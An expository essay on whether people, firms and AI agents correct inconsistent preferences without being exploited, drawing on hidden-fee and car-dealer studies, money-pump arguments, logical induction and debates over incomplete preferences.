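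| Does not expect the fees | £100 | £60 |
| Knows about the fees and avoids them | £30 | £60 |

If the rival advertises to warn people about the hidden fees, a customer who believes the warning can avoid them, and so prefers to stay at the first bank for £30. The rival pays for the advertisement and gains no customers. Laibson calls this the "curse of education" because teaching customers makes them less profitable, even for the firm that teaches them.

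In this example, competition returns all the money from hidden fees to customers as a lower yearly charge, although careful customers benefit at the expense of careless ones. Real markets may return less. Heidhues and colleagues point out that if banks earned enough from fees, competition would push them to pay people to open accounts. Those payments would attract people who wanted only the money and would never pay a fee. Banks therefore don't offer them and keep some of the profit.

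The CARD Act, a 2009 US law, limited credit card fees. If competition had already been returning the fee income to cardholders, card companies should have made up for the loss by charging more in other ways. Agarwal and Chomsisengphet describe an analysis that found no sign of higher interest charges or less lending, and estimated that the law saved consumers $11.9 billion a year. People with low credit scores saved the most relative to what they owed.

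### Lessons that fade

In a market with hidden fees, people lose money when they make mistakes and can learn from the loss, whereas a competitive market can keep Naif's losses at zero. Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2013), in *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, studied four million monthly credit card statements. Paying a fee one month reduced the fees people paid the next month by 40%. Over the first four years of an account, monthly fee payments fell by 75%.

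Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that what cardholders had learned faded by about 10% or more each month. At 10% a month, a 40% reduction would shrink to about 11% after a year and 3% after two years. People on higher incomes learned twice as fast as those on lower incomes and forgot half as quickly.

A credit card fee is usually a penalty for a lapse, such as a missed payment, rather than for an inconsistency. But if people forget what they learn from losses of any kind, rare losses correct inconsistencies even less than the correction-rate model suggests, because the model treats every correction as permanent. The household in that model faced its decision about once every four years. If it forgot 10% of what it still remembered each month, it would retain less than 1% of the lesson by its next decision. Even a dealer who trades every day may need an occasional loss as a reminder.

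Information may have less effect when it doesn't come with a loss. The CARD Act also made card companies tell customers how much interest they would save by paying off their balance in 36 months. Agarwal and Chomsisengphet found that slightly more people began paying the suggested amount, but found no evidence that total payments changed. The comparison with fees is loose, because avoiding a fee is much easier than paying off a debt.

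Gym memberships show how people can keep losing money without learning much from it. Heidhues and colleagues cite DellaVigna and Malmendier's 2006 finding that most people who buy an expensive membership hardly use it. Paying for frequent visits is inconsistent with then staying at home. A later study by Nardotto looked at people who had chosen a membership when paying per visit would have been cheaper. They overestimated both how often they would go and how often they had already gone, and experience did little to improve their choice of contract. Every bill showed the cost, but because they misremembered their visits, they didn't realize how little they were getting for it.

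### Car dealers who choose the wrong contract

One might expect firms to do better than gym members, particularly when large sums are at stake. In *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tested this with dealers for a large car manufacturer in the United States. Each year from 2017 to 2019, a dealer could join a bonus scheme under one of two contracts. One cost $40,000 and paid high bonuses for meeting sales targets. The other cost $20,000 and paid lower bonuses for the same targets.

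In 2018 and 2019, the expensive contract paid exactly twice the bonuses of the cheap one. A dealer who would earn $60,000 in bonuses on the cheap contract, for a profit of $40,000, would make a profit of $80,000 on the expensive one. A dealer who would earn only $10,000 in bonuses on the cheap contract would lose money on either and should not have joined. The cheap contract was therefore never the most profitable choice, although a cautious dealer might have picked it to limit a possible loss.

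Over the three years, 20% of enrolled dealers' choices turned out not to be the most profitable. These mistakes cost an average of $18,453 a year, and the costliest tenth averaged $58,138. The most common mistake was choosing the cheap contract when the expensive one would have paid more.

Some of these dealers were unlucky, since they had to choose before they knew how many cars they would sell. But bad luck probably can't explain all the mistakes. One group of dealers gave up between $50,000 and $60,000 by choosing the cheap contract. To justify that choice, the typical dealer in this group would have had to expect sales to fall by more than 27%, which happened in fewer than 5% of cases.

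Competition reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. Huffman and colleagues estimated several models, one of which implies an error rate of 34% for a dealer with a local monopoly and 16% under perfect competition. The actual rate in the most competitive quarter of the data was 17%. Estimates for perfect competition ranged from 6% to 18% depending on the method, and the lowest was too imprecise to rule out zero.

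In Huffman and colleagues' three years of data, dealers' decisions improved mainly because surviving dealers made better choices. Leaving out the 461 dealers who closed made almost no difference to the results. This gives little support to the argument, often made by economists, that competition gets rid of mistakes by driving the firms that make them out of business. Huffman and colleagues suspect that many of the mistakes came from inattention, and that competition prompted dealers to pay attention.

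Competition can therefore reduce or increase the pressure on an agent to correct itself, depending partly on whether those who might exploit the agent compete with each other or the agent competes with its own rivals. Traders who compete for Naif's business protect her from losses that might have led her to correct herself. Car dealers have to compete with other dealers, which gives them more reason to examine their own decisions.

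The study shows that losing money is often not enough to correct an error, even for a business that faces the same decision every year. From one year to the next, 89% of enrolled dealers kept the same contract. A dealer on the cheap contract could see what it had earned but had to work out what the other contract would have paid, though in 2018 and 2019 this only meant doubling a number. The dealers' mistakes were not inconsistencies, because a dealer can choose an unprofitable contract without contradicting its other choices.

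The size of the loss seems to matter. Dealers who stood to gain $100,000 or more from the expensive contract almost always chose it, and most dealers on the wrong contract were giving up less than $10,000. This fits the idea that the errors that cost least last longest, although the dealers with the most to gain were also the largest and may have been better run in other ways.

### Traders who have seen it all before

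Established dealerships also made fewer mistakes, choosing wrongly 20% of the time compared with 33% for new ones. Huffman and colleagues could not tell whether dealers had learned from experience or whether the better ones had been more likely to survive.

The best-known evidence on experience comes from the economist John List, who in 2003 compared professional traders of sports memorabilia and collectors' pins with ordinary customers. He was looking for the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more just because one owns it. Someone with this tendency might refuse to swap a mug for a pen, but also refuse the reverse swap if they had been given the pen instead. According to Huffman and colleagues, List found the effect among ordinary customers, but it was negligible among the professionals.

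The correction-rate model would predict this. A trader who overvalues the goods they own will miss sales week after week, and can watch other traders make them. But comparing professionals with customers does not show that trading changed how anyone values goods, because people who are attached to their possessions may never become traders.

Professional financial traders keep some costly habits despite their experience. Huffman and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Haigh and List, which found that professional traders showed myopic loss aversion. They turned down gambles that would pay off over time because each short-term loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. A card dealer who refuses a good offer may regret it the same afternoon, when nobody makes a better one, but a financial trader who avoids a good investment may need years of results to see what it cost, and by then could blame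 the market.

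## Can an agent correct an inconsistency that nobody has exploited?

People in one arbitrage experiment became more consistent just by hearing how a money pump works. That counts against the strong claim that agents correct inconsistencies only after being exploited, but a researcher had to point out the problem. An agent would find it harder to correct an inconsistency that nobody has exploited or mentioned, in a choice it may never face.

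Suppose a relocation firm uses a program to buy homes for its staff. The program compares two homes at a time on view, space and quiet, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. It will pay £1,000 to swap a home for one it prefers. Its database of 10,000 homes includes a lighthouse, a castle and a windmill that will probably never be for sale.

| | View | Space | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
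| Lighthouse | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Castle | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Windmill | Worst | Middle | Best |

The program prefers the lighthouse to the castle for its view and quiet, the castle to the windmill for its view and space, and the windmill to the lighthouse for its space and quiet. A trader who owned all three could charge it £3,000 for a series of swaps that left it where it started.

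### Three routes to consistency

Philosophers usually use money pumps to argue that rationality requires agents to be consistent. Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that writers on AI safety use money pumps to predict that advanced AI will be consistent. For this prediction to come true, something must make AI consistent. Grace (2021) suggests three possibilities in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*: an agent may reform itself, its designers or a selection process may make it more consistent, or consistent rivals may outcompete it.

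An agent that can change itself only has to foresee a loss to correct the inconsistency that would cause it. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, argued that any system able to model and improve itself would look for ways it could lose resources for nothing and remove them. He contrasted this with evolution, which "only fixes the bugs that are currently being exploited". In his view, this is why people are very rational in situations that were common in our evolutionary past and less so in others. Omohundro therefore accepted something like the strong claim for evolution but rejected it for agents that can rewrite themselves. If the housing program could do this, it might work out what a trader could charge it and change its rule before any trader appeared.

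AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions for an agent to correct its own inconsistency. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the realistic chance of a loss must be large enough for the agent to prioritize fixing it. The agent must also treat the possible loss as a reason to become consistent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. None of these conditions requires a loss to have happened.

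Designers can also fix an inconsistency before anyone exploits it. A programmer might find the lighthouse cycle in a test, before the firm has bought anything. But designers mainly want an agent to share their preferences, and consistency may only be a by-product. Grace imagines an AI that pays $15 for a red ball on Tuesdays, although its owner would refuse to pay $13. The AI may be consistent, because it can value Tuesday's balls differently, but its owner still has a reason to change it. A firm that never expects to buy a lighthouse has little reason to care how its program ranks one.

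Selection responds only to losses that have already happened, though an earlier version of the agent may have suffered them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher quoted in *Agency and Coherence*, describes an agent that loses an apple by trading five apples for something, that thing for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples. Training that rewards the agent for having more apples will discourage these trades, even if nobody examines its preferences as a whole. But if no version of the housing program encounters the lighthouse, the castle and the windmill in training, the program can't lose money on them there.

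Competition also depends on actual losses, but those losses need not come from exploitation. Grace gives the example of a company that goes through three chief executives, each with different priorities, and wastes effort starting and abandoning policies. A steadier rival could overtake the company without ever trading with it, and the company might close without becoming any more consistent. Competition would not remove the lighthouse cycle, since a cycle that never affects a purchase wastes nothing.

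Only self-reform and deliberate design, then, can correct an inconsistency that has never cost anyone anything.

### What strong optimisation would remove

Yudkowsky's broader argument appears in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Optimisation here means any process that makes an agent better at getting what it wants, including training, redesign and self-reform. His main example is a money pump in which a traveller with cyclic preferences between three cities spends $150 on taxis and ends up back in Berkeley. The argument has four steps:

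1. Inconsistencies correspond to behaviour that is worse, by the agent's own standards, than some alternative.
2. Optimisation that is strong and general enough will remove this behaviour if the better alternative is cheap to compute.
3. If people can predict a particular inconsistency, it must be cheap to compute, so a more capable agent can find it too.
4. People will therefore be unable to predict any particular inconsistency in such an agent.

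Perfect consistency would take too much computing, so the conclusion is only that the agent will appear consistent to people. For example, an agent might give a theorem a 30% chance of being true. If someone then asks for the chance that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true, the agent might answer 60% because the lemma suggests a proof. Two statements cannot be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, but the agent never held both opinions at once.

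According to the Arbital article, optimisation can work by removing particular behaviours that have already caused losses. But step 3 also allows an agent to remove an inconsistency in advance, and an agent can easily calculate some losses without suffering them. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person holds the 10% chance and pays a penny to swap it for the 9% chance. Two ten-sided dice will decide the result, and both gambles pay nothing unless the first die shows a 9. If it does, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the person pays another penny to swap back. They lose one or two pennies for nothing, and anyone who knows their preferences can work this out before the dice are rolled.

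The lighthouse cycle is just as easy to find. However, Yudkowsky allows that some predictable inconsistencies may do the agent no harm, in which case removing them isn't worth even a little computing power. A cycle among three homes that are never for sale is nearly harmless, so his argument gives little reason to expect optimisation to target it.

Optimisation might still remove the lighthouse cycle by accident. If three homes are equally likely to rank in any order on each of the three qualities, the two-out-of-three rule produces a cycle one time in 18. Fifty ordinary flats form 19,600 groups of three, so about 1,090 should be cycles, and some might cost the firm money. If the firm responds by giving every home a total score, it will remove the lighthouse cycle too, but the cycle will survive if the firm only corrects the rankings of particular flats. Yudkowsky's requirement that optimisation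 be general is therefore crucial for inconsistencies that have never been exploited.

More capable agents may not be more consistent. Marginal Revolution's *Are smarter entities more coherent?* (2023) quotes an essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who compared animals, people, organisations and machine learning models. His results suggested that the smarter entities tended to be less coherent. Marginal Revolution calls the essay speculative, and it concerns whether entities pursue a consistent goal, a broader question than whether their preferences form cycles.

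### Exploiters who go looking

An inconsistency that has been harmless for years can start to cause harm if somebody looks for it. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of simple replicators with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. These reflexes lead some replicators in circles. In a lifeless environment, those replicators fall only into traps that arise by chance. Once consistent agents exist, they can gain by finding inconsistent ones and setting traps for them.

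Searching for an inconsistency can be cheap. Suppose any trader can query the housing program to learn which of two flats it prefers. Comparing every pair among 50 flats takes 1,225 queries, which would cost £12.25 at a penny each. The trader then counts how many comparisons each flat wins. In a consistent ranking, the best flat wins 49, the next wins 48, and so on down to zero. If two flats have the same number of wins, the program's preferences must contain a cycle.

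The trader needs only three questions to find the lighthouse cycle, because each of the three homes beats exactly one of the others. Exploiting it is much harder, since the trader would have to get hold of all three buildings. But if the owners ever decided to sell, a trader who already knew about the cycle could act at once. A search like this also gives the program more reason to reform early, because past experience of random offers would be a poor guide to its future losses. (Rival traders might undercut one another, as they did for Naif, and leave little profit for whoever did the searching.)

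*Agency and Coherence* argues that AI models trained alone face less pressure to be consistent than they would among hostile agents, though enough training could have the same effect. A reader commenting on the post adds that inconsistency may even be an advantage when nobody exploits it. Suppose one agent never makes a mistake, while another errs on 1% of steps but takes 1% less time per step. The faster agent has a 50.5% chance of completing 68 steps without a mistake, so it wins slightly more than half of races that long. The reader notes that this calculation fails once a consistent agent can exploit those mistakes, but such an agent has to evolve first.

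### Noticing the conflict

Reflection can't correct an inconsistency that the agent never finds. An agent with *n* beliefs has *n(n − 1)/2* pairs to compare, or nearly 50 million for 10,000 beliefs. A person checking one pair a second for eight hours a day would need almost five years to compare them all.

An agent that checked its beliefs only in pairs would miss some conflicts. Suppose someone believes that it will rain on Saturday or Sunday, that it won't rain on Saturday, and that it won't rain on Sunday. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but all three could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* treats checking a set of specifications for consistency as an example of a standard computing problem called SAT. The most basic method is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. According to logic notes from the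 University of Miami, a table for *N* basic statements has 2^*N* rows.

| Basic statements | Pairs | Rows in the truth table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 435 | About 1 billion |
| 100 | 4,950 | About 1.3 × 10^30 |

Cleverer methods can often skip most of the rows, but an agent with many connected beliefs still cannot count on checking them all.

Preferences like the housing program's are easier to check. The program could run the trader's questions on every pair of homes and count how often each home wins. For 10,000 homes, that takes about 50 million comparisons, a small job for a computer. The difficulty of noticing conflicts is a weak objection in this case.

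This objection is much stronger for people. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argues that people can compare only the beliefs they have in mind at one time, and short-term memory holds about six items. The rest stay in long-term memory. He likens it to a filing system, in which people often miss connections between different files. In one example, Smith lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. He knows that flames ignite petrol, but he has filed that fact under ways to start a fire and the match under ways to see in the dark.

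Cherniak explains cyclic preferences in the same way, since people may never think about all three preferences at once. A person with the lighthouse cycle would need a prompt to think about all three homes together, most likely an offer to sell them. Because such offers are rare, the person is unlikely to be exploited, but also unlikely to notice the inconsistency unless they deliberately look for it.

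People may also notice an inconsistency and reasonably leave it alone. Cherniak discusses someone who believes that at least one of their beliefs is false. This belief is almost certainly true, but adding it to the others guarantees that the set is inconsistent. Cherniak thinks this is acceptable when the set is large, because a large set is very likely to be inconsistent already, and the person loses little by adding one more conflict.

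### When reform costs more than it saves

Omohundro accepted that self-improvement has limits. An agent has to choose between acting and thinking about how to act, and at some point acting is worth more.

Suppose there is one chance in 100,000 that a trader will ever take £3,000 from the housing program by exploiting the lighthouse cycle. The expected loss is then 3p. A programmer paid £50 an hour earns that in about two seconds, so the firm should not pay anyone to fix the cycle. But if the program could fix itself for a hundredth of a penny, the fix would be worth making. An agent that can change itself cheaply may therefore remove inconsistencies that would not be worth paying a person to fix.

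Correcting an inconsistency can also do damage. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, warn that an agent that tries to maximise a single measure of value may sacrifice everything the measure leaves out. For example, the housing program rejects a vast warehouse with no view and constant noise, because nearly any flat beats it on two of the three counts. If the firm replaces this rule with a total score and gives too many points for space, the warehouse could beat every flat. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values might prefer to tolerate a few cycles.

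People rarely fall victim to money pumps, and Armstrong and colleagues argue that an AI that could limit its losses as well as people do would be under little pressure to become fully consistent. They think this pressure is strongest in a competitive environment, where someone is more likely to exploit the agent.

Grace does not claim that the pressure is strong. She notes that it has failed to make people consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, though she sees this as uncertain evidence about AI, because computers have taken much less time than evolution to do some of the things people can do, and social animals may even benefit from some inconsistencies, such as hypocrisy. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant", which fairly describes the pressure from a 3p expected loss on a lighthouse.

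### Does an inconsistent agent have reason to change?

An agent that appears inconsistent may simply have unusual tastes. Rohin Shah, the AI researcher Grace was answering, had pointed out that any behaviour can be the best way to achieve some goal. A program that pays to swap the lighthouse for the windmill, the windmill for the castle, and the castle for the lighthouse might want to own each of them in turn. Similarly, Grace notes that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump.

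She argues that consistency depends on what produces the behaviour. She imagines an AI assistant that agrees to buy its user a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting evening-only access. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes it upgraded for. If it wanted that exact sequence of deals, it has no reason to change. If it wanted a good membership and to save money, but weighed the two differently each time, then it has wasted money by its own standards.

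In a comment on Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody has a satisfactory account of these internal preferences, and that Grace ends up defining them by behaviour. This could be a serious problem for an agent that cannot tell whether it is going round in circles or enjoying variety, but not for the housing program, whose rule anyone can read in its code. Shah agreed with Grace that an agent that already cares about some outcomes has reason to pursue them more consistently, but both were unsure how strong that pressure is.

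Even an agent with clear preferences may see no reason to change them. After three swaps, the program has the same lighthouse and £3,000 less. It could conclude that its preferences are faulty, or that the £3,000 was well spent because every swap gave it a home it preferred. Grace says in a footnote that it is unclear whether a truly incoherent creature should want to reform, though she guesses that such creatures often do.

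The program would also have to decide which preference to give up. Reversing any one of the three would give it a consistent ranking, but each choice would put a different home on top. If it came to prefer the castle to the lighthouse, it would pay £1,000 to swap the lighthouse for the castle, a trade it would currently refuse. That change could make it worse off by its current preferences.

The taxi example in the Arbital article suggests a solution. The traveller's preferences between cities form a cycle, but their preference for more money is consistent. They can therefore see that being in Berkeley is better than being in Berkeley with $150 less, without knowing which city is best. The housing program can judge its three swaps the same way. This would not help an agent whose preferences about money were also inconsistent.

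But the program could act on that judgment without choosing a favourite home, by refusing to pay for any home it has already swapped away. A trader could still sell it the windmill and then the castle for £2,000, but could not sell the lighthouse back to it and start again. This rule would limit the program's possible loss before it had suffered any, but its preferences would still form a cycle.

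## How consistent must an agent be to resist exploiters of limited skill?

The housing program can block one trick by refusing to buy back a home it has swapped away, although its preferences still form a cycle. Whether that is enough to protect it depends on what other tricks traders know. An exploiter usually has to find an inconsistency before profiting from it, and some inconsistencies are much harder to find than others.

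### Three friends and a party

A host has invited three friends, A, B and C, to a party. An agent gives each of them a 1/2 chance of coming, but is also certain that exactly one friend in each pair will come.

The agent's beliefs about any one pair are consistent. Its beliefs about A and B, for example, are the ones it should hold if a coin toss will decide which of the two comes. So a trader who looks at one pair at a time can't find a set of bets that is certain to make money.

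But the three pairs cannot all disagree. Each friend either comes or stays away, so at least two must do the same thing. Since the agent is certain that each pair will disagree, it regards £1 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if that pair disagrees. A trader who sells it all three tickets collects £3.

| Friends who come | Pairs that disagree | Trader pays out | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
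| None | 0 | Nothing | £3 |
| One | 2 | £2 | £1 |
| Two | 2 | £2 | £1 |
| All three | 0 | Nothing | £3 |

The agent could become consistent by lowering each of its three probabilities from 1 to 2/3, so that the tickets cost £2 in total. Each probability would change by 1/3, and the trader's guaranteed profit was also a third of a pound per ticket. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof that the most a trader can be sure of making per £1 ticket always equals the smallest change that would make the agent consistent, measured by the probability that changes most.

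### Traders who combine only a few claims

When an inconsistency involves more beliefs, exploiting it can require combining more bets. Suppose 101 guests sit at a round table, each drinking either tea or coffee, and the agent is certain that every guest has a different drink from the guest on their left. This is impossible, because the drinks would have to alternate around the table and 101 is an odd number. But any 100 of the agent's 101 beliefs could be true together. A trader can therefore guarantee a profit only by selling the agent all 101 tickets, which brings in £101 and pays out at most £100.

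An agent is locally consistent at level *k* if every group of up to *k* of its probabilities is consistent on its own. The agent with the party beliefs is locally consistent at level 2 but not at level 3, and the one with the tea and coffee beliefs reaches level 100 but not 101. Dragonevskiy states the general result that an agent resists every trader who combines at most *k* claims if and only if it is locally consistent at level *k*. A trader who bets on only *k* claims wins or loses according to those claims alone, so the ordinary Dutch book result applies to each group separately.

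The number of groups grows quickly with *k*. An agent with 1,000 beliefs would have to check this many:

| Size of group | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 |
| 3 | About 166 million |
| 5 | About 8 trillion |

For any fixed *k*, the work of checking consistency up to level *k* grows only as a power of the number of beliefs, so a computer can manage it when *k* is small. Checking all the beliefs together is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. It is at least as hard as SAT, because an agent certain of every claim on a list is consistent only if the claims can all be true together. An agent with many connected beliefs may therefore have to settle for consistency up to some level.

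Dragonevskiy builds on existing mathematics. Georgakopoulos and colleagues (1988) and Pitowsky (1991) established how hard it is to check for full consistency, and work on local consistency goes back to Sherali and Adams (1990) and to Wainwright and Jordan (2008). The new part is the translation between levels of consistency and the skill of traders. Dragonevskiy goes on to apply these ideas to language models.

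Traders, like the agent, have difficulty finding deep inconsistencies, which gives those inconsistencies some protection from exploitation. The protection is uneven because *k* is only a rough measure of skill. For example, anyone who thinks of following the drinks round the table will find the contradiction, even though it takes 101 steps.

If an agent meets only traders who combine two claims, it can learn from their arbitrage only to make each pair of claims consistent. It could still lose an ordinary bet, but if A and B both come to the party and it loses £1 on its bet about them, it learns only that it was too confident about A and B, not that its three certainties could never all have been right.

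### Traders who know more mathematics

A trader can also be skilled by knowing facts that the agent has not worked out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not calculated the digit might sensibly give this a 10% chance, but mathematics settles the answer, so the rules of probability require either 0 or 1. A trader who has calculated the digit can buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true, at the agent's price of 10p, and be sure to gain.

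Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't in order to exploit it. To be safe from every possible bookmaker, an agent would have to know every logical truth. Ian Hacking, and later Eells, wanted a weaker test that a limited reasoner could pass.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the full account of such a test. Every day, an agent assigns a probability to each statement in a mathematical language. Each probability is also the price in dollars at which the agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A separate program slowly publishes proofs. The traders are computer programs that read the price history and place orders. They must run in polynomial time, so their calculations on day *n* take no longer than some fixed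 power of *n*.

On any day, the proofs published so far leave open various possibilities about which statements are true, and a trader's wealth may depend on which possibility is correct. A trader exploits the agent if its wealth, across all days and all the possibilities still open on each day, is bounded below but not above. Such a trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent that no polynomial-time trader exploits is a logical inductor.

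Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on it makes a guaranteed 50 cents every day, so it exploits the agent.

Traders can profit from a statement and its opposite whenever the two prices don't add up to $1, without understanding either statement or knowing which is true. Similarly, if an agent faced a new version of the party problem every day and always priced the three tickets at $3 in total, a simple program could exploit it by selling it all three. A logical inductor's prices for these tickets must therefore eventually total about $2 or less, even if it cannot tell which pairs disagree.

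Garrabrant and colleagues described a computer program and proved that it is a logical inductor. Each day, the program simulates a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and adds their orders together. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders would make almost no profit. This is a precise example of an agent correcting itself without being exploited, because it works out what traders would do before it sets its prices. The program is far too slow for practical use.

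### What logical induction leaves uncorrected

A logical inductor becomes fully consistent only in the limit of infinitely many days. On any particular day, its probabilities can be badly wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues note that on day 17 it might give a statement a 1% chance of being true, but give a 12% chance that this statement and another are both true.

"Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor remains one even if all its probabilities are changed on a finite number of days. It could, for example, give every statement a probability of zero on day 23. A trader could then get two free tickets, one paying $1 if a statement is true and the other paying $1 if it is false, and be certain of $1 from each pair. But a trader can make only a finite amount in one day, and an inductor fails the test only if a trader's profits grow without limit. An inductor with a one-off inconsistency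 can therefore pass, even though the test includes every polynomial-time trader.

No one can calculate in general how long the inductor will take to correct itself. Suppose a program could name, for every statement that has a proof, a day after which the inductor would always be nearly certain of it. One could then find out whether a statement has a proof by searching for one while watching the statement's price after the named day. If no proof exists, the price eventually stays below certainty, which would show that there is none. Logicians have shown that no program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof, so no program can name the days either.

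The test also depends on which traders take part. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that stricter limits on the traders' computing time would produce "dumber" inductors that run faster. These inductors could leave uncorrected some patterns that slower, more sophisticated traders would have found.

### Does avoiding exploitation require maximising expected utility?

An agent maximises expected utility if it scores every outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest average. An agent behaves as if it does this when its preferences obey four rules, including transitivity. Some writers on AI argue that breaking any of the rules makes an agent exploitable, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that it will therefore act as if it maximises expected utility.

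The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) rejects both premises. He argues against the first by pointing out that nobody has found a money pump that works on people who break the rule called continuity. Suppose someone prefers a holiday abroad to staying at home, and staying at home to dying. Continuity says they should accept some risk of death for the holiday, if the risk is small enough. A person who breaks the rule refuses any risk at all. They would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of death from the trip, and the same to remove a risk of one in a trillion. This may be foolish, but they get a safer trip for their penny, so it isn't a sure loss.

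Against the second premise, Bales argues that complete protection may not be worth the effort. It helps only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Even then, that person could turn to fraud or use better information, which consistent preferences don't protect against. The agent might do better to spend the effort on understanding the stock market. Bales also notes that many company boards decide by majority vote. This can produce cycles in the same way as the housing program's two-out-of-three rule, yet boards still use it despite fierce commercial competition.

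Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that advanced AI may come closer to maximising expected utility than it otherwise would, especially in situations it often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk. It might, for instance, resist the tricks that people can carry out but remain vulnerable to other tricks. This prediction rests on pressure from likely exploiters, so it gives no reason to expect consistency in choices that nobody will ever exploit.

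### Preferences with gaps

Completeness, another of the four rules, requires that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or values them equally. Thornley argues that an agent can break this rule without becoming exploitable. For example, someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they valued the two equally, adding £1 to the egg should make them choose the egg. If it doesn't, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

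A trader might try to exploit the gap with two offers. The owner first swaps the egg for the album, then pays £1 to swap the album back for the egg. Neither swap goes against the owner's preferences, but the owner ends up with the same egg and £1 less.

Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once the owner has given up the egg for the album, they keep the album and refuse to pay £1 to get the egg back. If the agent's other preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the rule never makes it act against a preference. The agent avoids the loss by remembering what it has turned down, and the gap in its preferences remains.

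### Gains that the agent misses

Critics reply that an agent should do more than avoid losses. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes a weak requirement that nobody can money-pump the agent from a strong requirement that the agent also takes guaranteed gains. One speaker in the dialogue expects systems that are good at getting what they want to meet both requirements.

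*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, uses pizza to illustrate the problem. Suppose an agent has a mushroom pizza and would rather have pepperoni, but has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. It can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If it accepts only swaps it strictly prefers, it refuses the anchovy and never gets the pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents like this will tend to fill the gaps in their preferences by committing in advance to certain trades or by modifying themselves.

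In a comment on the post, Thornley answers that an agent that foresees both swaps doesn't need to fill the gap in its preferences. It can make the first swap because getting the pepperoni pizza is better than keeping the mushroom. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal rule of this kind, in which the agent compares whole plans instead of single trades.

Thornley compares an agent that cannot see the second swap coming to someone who fails to buy a winning lottery ticket. As in the celeriac problem, the agent never learns that it could have had pepperoni, so missing out puts no pressure on it to change.

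Wentworth objects that real agents are usually somewhere in between, able to think about the future but not knowing which trades they will be offered. Thornley suggests that they treat the uncertain offer as a gamble. If the agent has a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni and would accept it, then taking the anchovy gives it an even chance of ending up with anchovy or pepperoni. The agent may have no preference between that gamble and the mushroom pizza, in which case neither choice is a mistake by its own standards.

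A designer or a training process might still fill the gaps for an agent that cannot look ahead. Thornley accepts this but shows that it helps only under certain conditions. Suppose that half the time, choosing anchovy leads to an offer of pepperoni, and the other half, choosing mushroom leads to an offer of a better anchovy pizza. An agent then misses an improvement half the time whether it always chooses mushroom, always chooses anchovy, or tosses a coin. If the first situation occurs 60% of the time, an agent that always chooses anchovy misses an improvement only 40% of the time.

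Wentworth suspects that examples like Thornley's work because they leave out most of the trades a real agent might meet. He agrees that an agent gains nothing from settling a preference it has no chance of ever trading on, but expects this to matter much less in a larger world with many more trades. That is plausible for an AI that buys and sells all day, but less so for choices among lighthouses and castles, where even on his account the pressure to settle a preference disappears as the chance of a trade falls to zero.

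Another commenter pointed out that Thornley's rule may itself make an agent behave more consistently over time, because every option the agent turns down limits what it can choose later. Thornley agrees, but replies that the agent would have to face a wide range of choices before its preferences became complete, which might take a very long time or never happen.

### When consistency makes decisions worse

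An agent with limited time may make better decisions if it tolerates some inconsistency. The philosopher David Thorstad argues this in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, using the example of a buyer choosing between automatic cars.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who cares about price first, and looks at safety only to break a tie, will always choose the cheapest car. These preferences are consistent but silly, because the buyer would give up three stars of safety to save a dollar. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and then compares safety. If car A is safer than B, and B is safer than C, and the prices in each pair are less than $1,000 apart, this buyer prefers A to B and B to C. But if C is $1,200 cheaper than A, the buyer also prefers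 C to A, so the preferences form a cycle.

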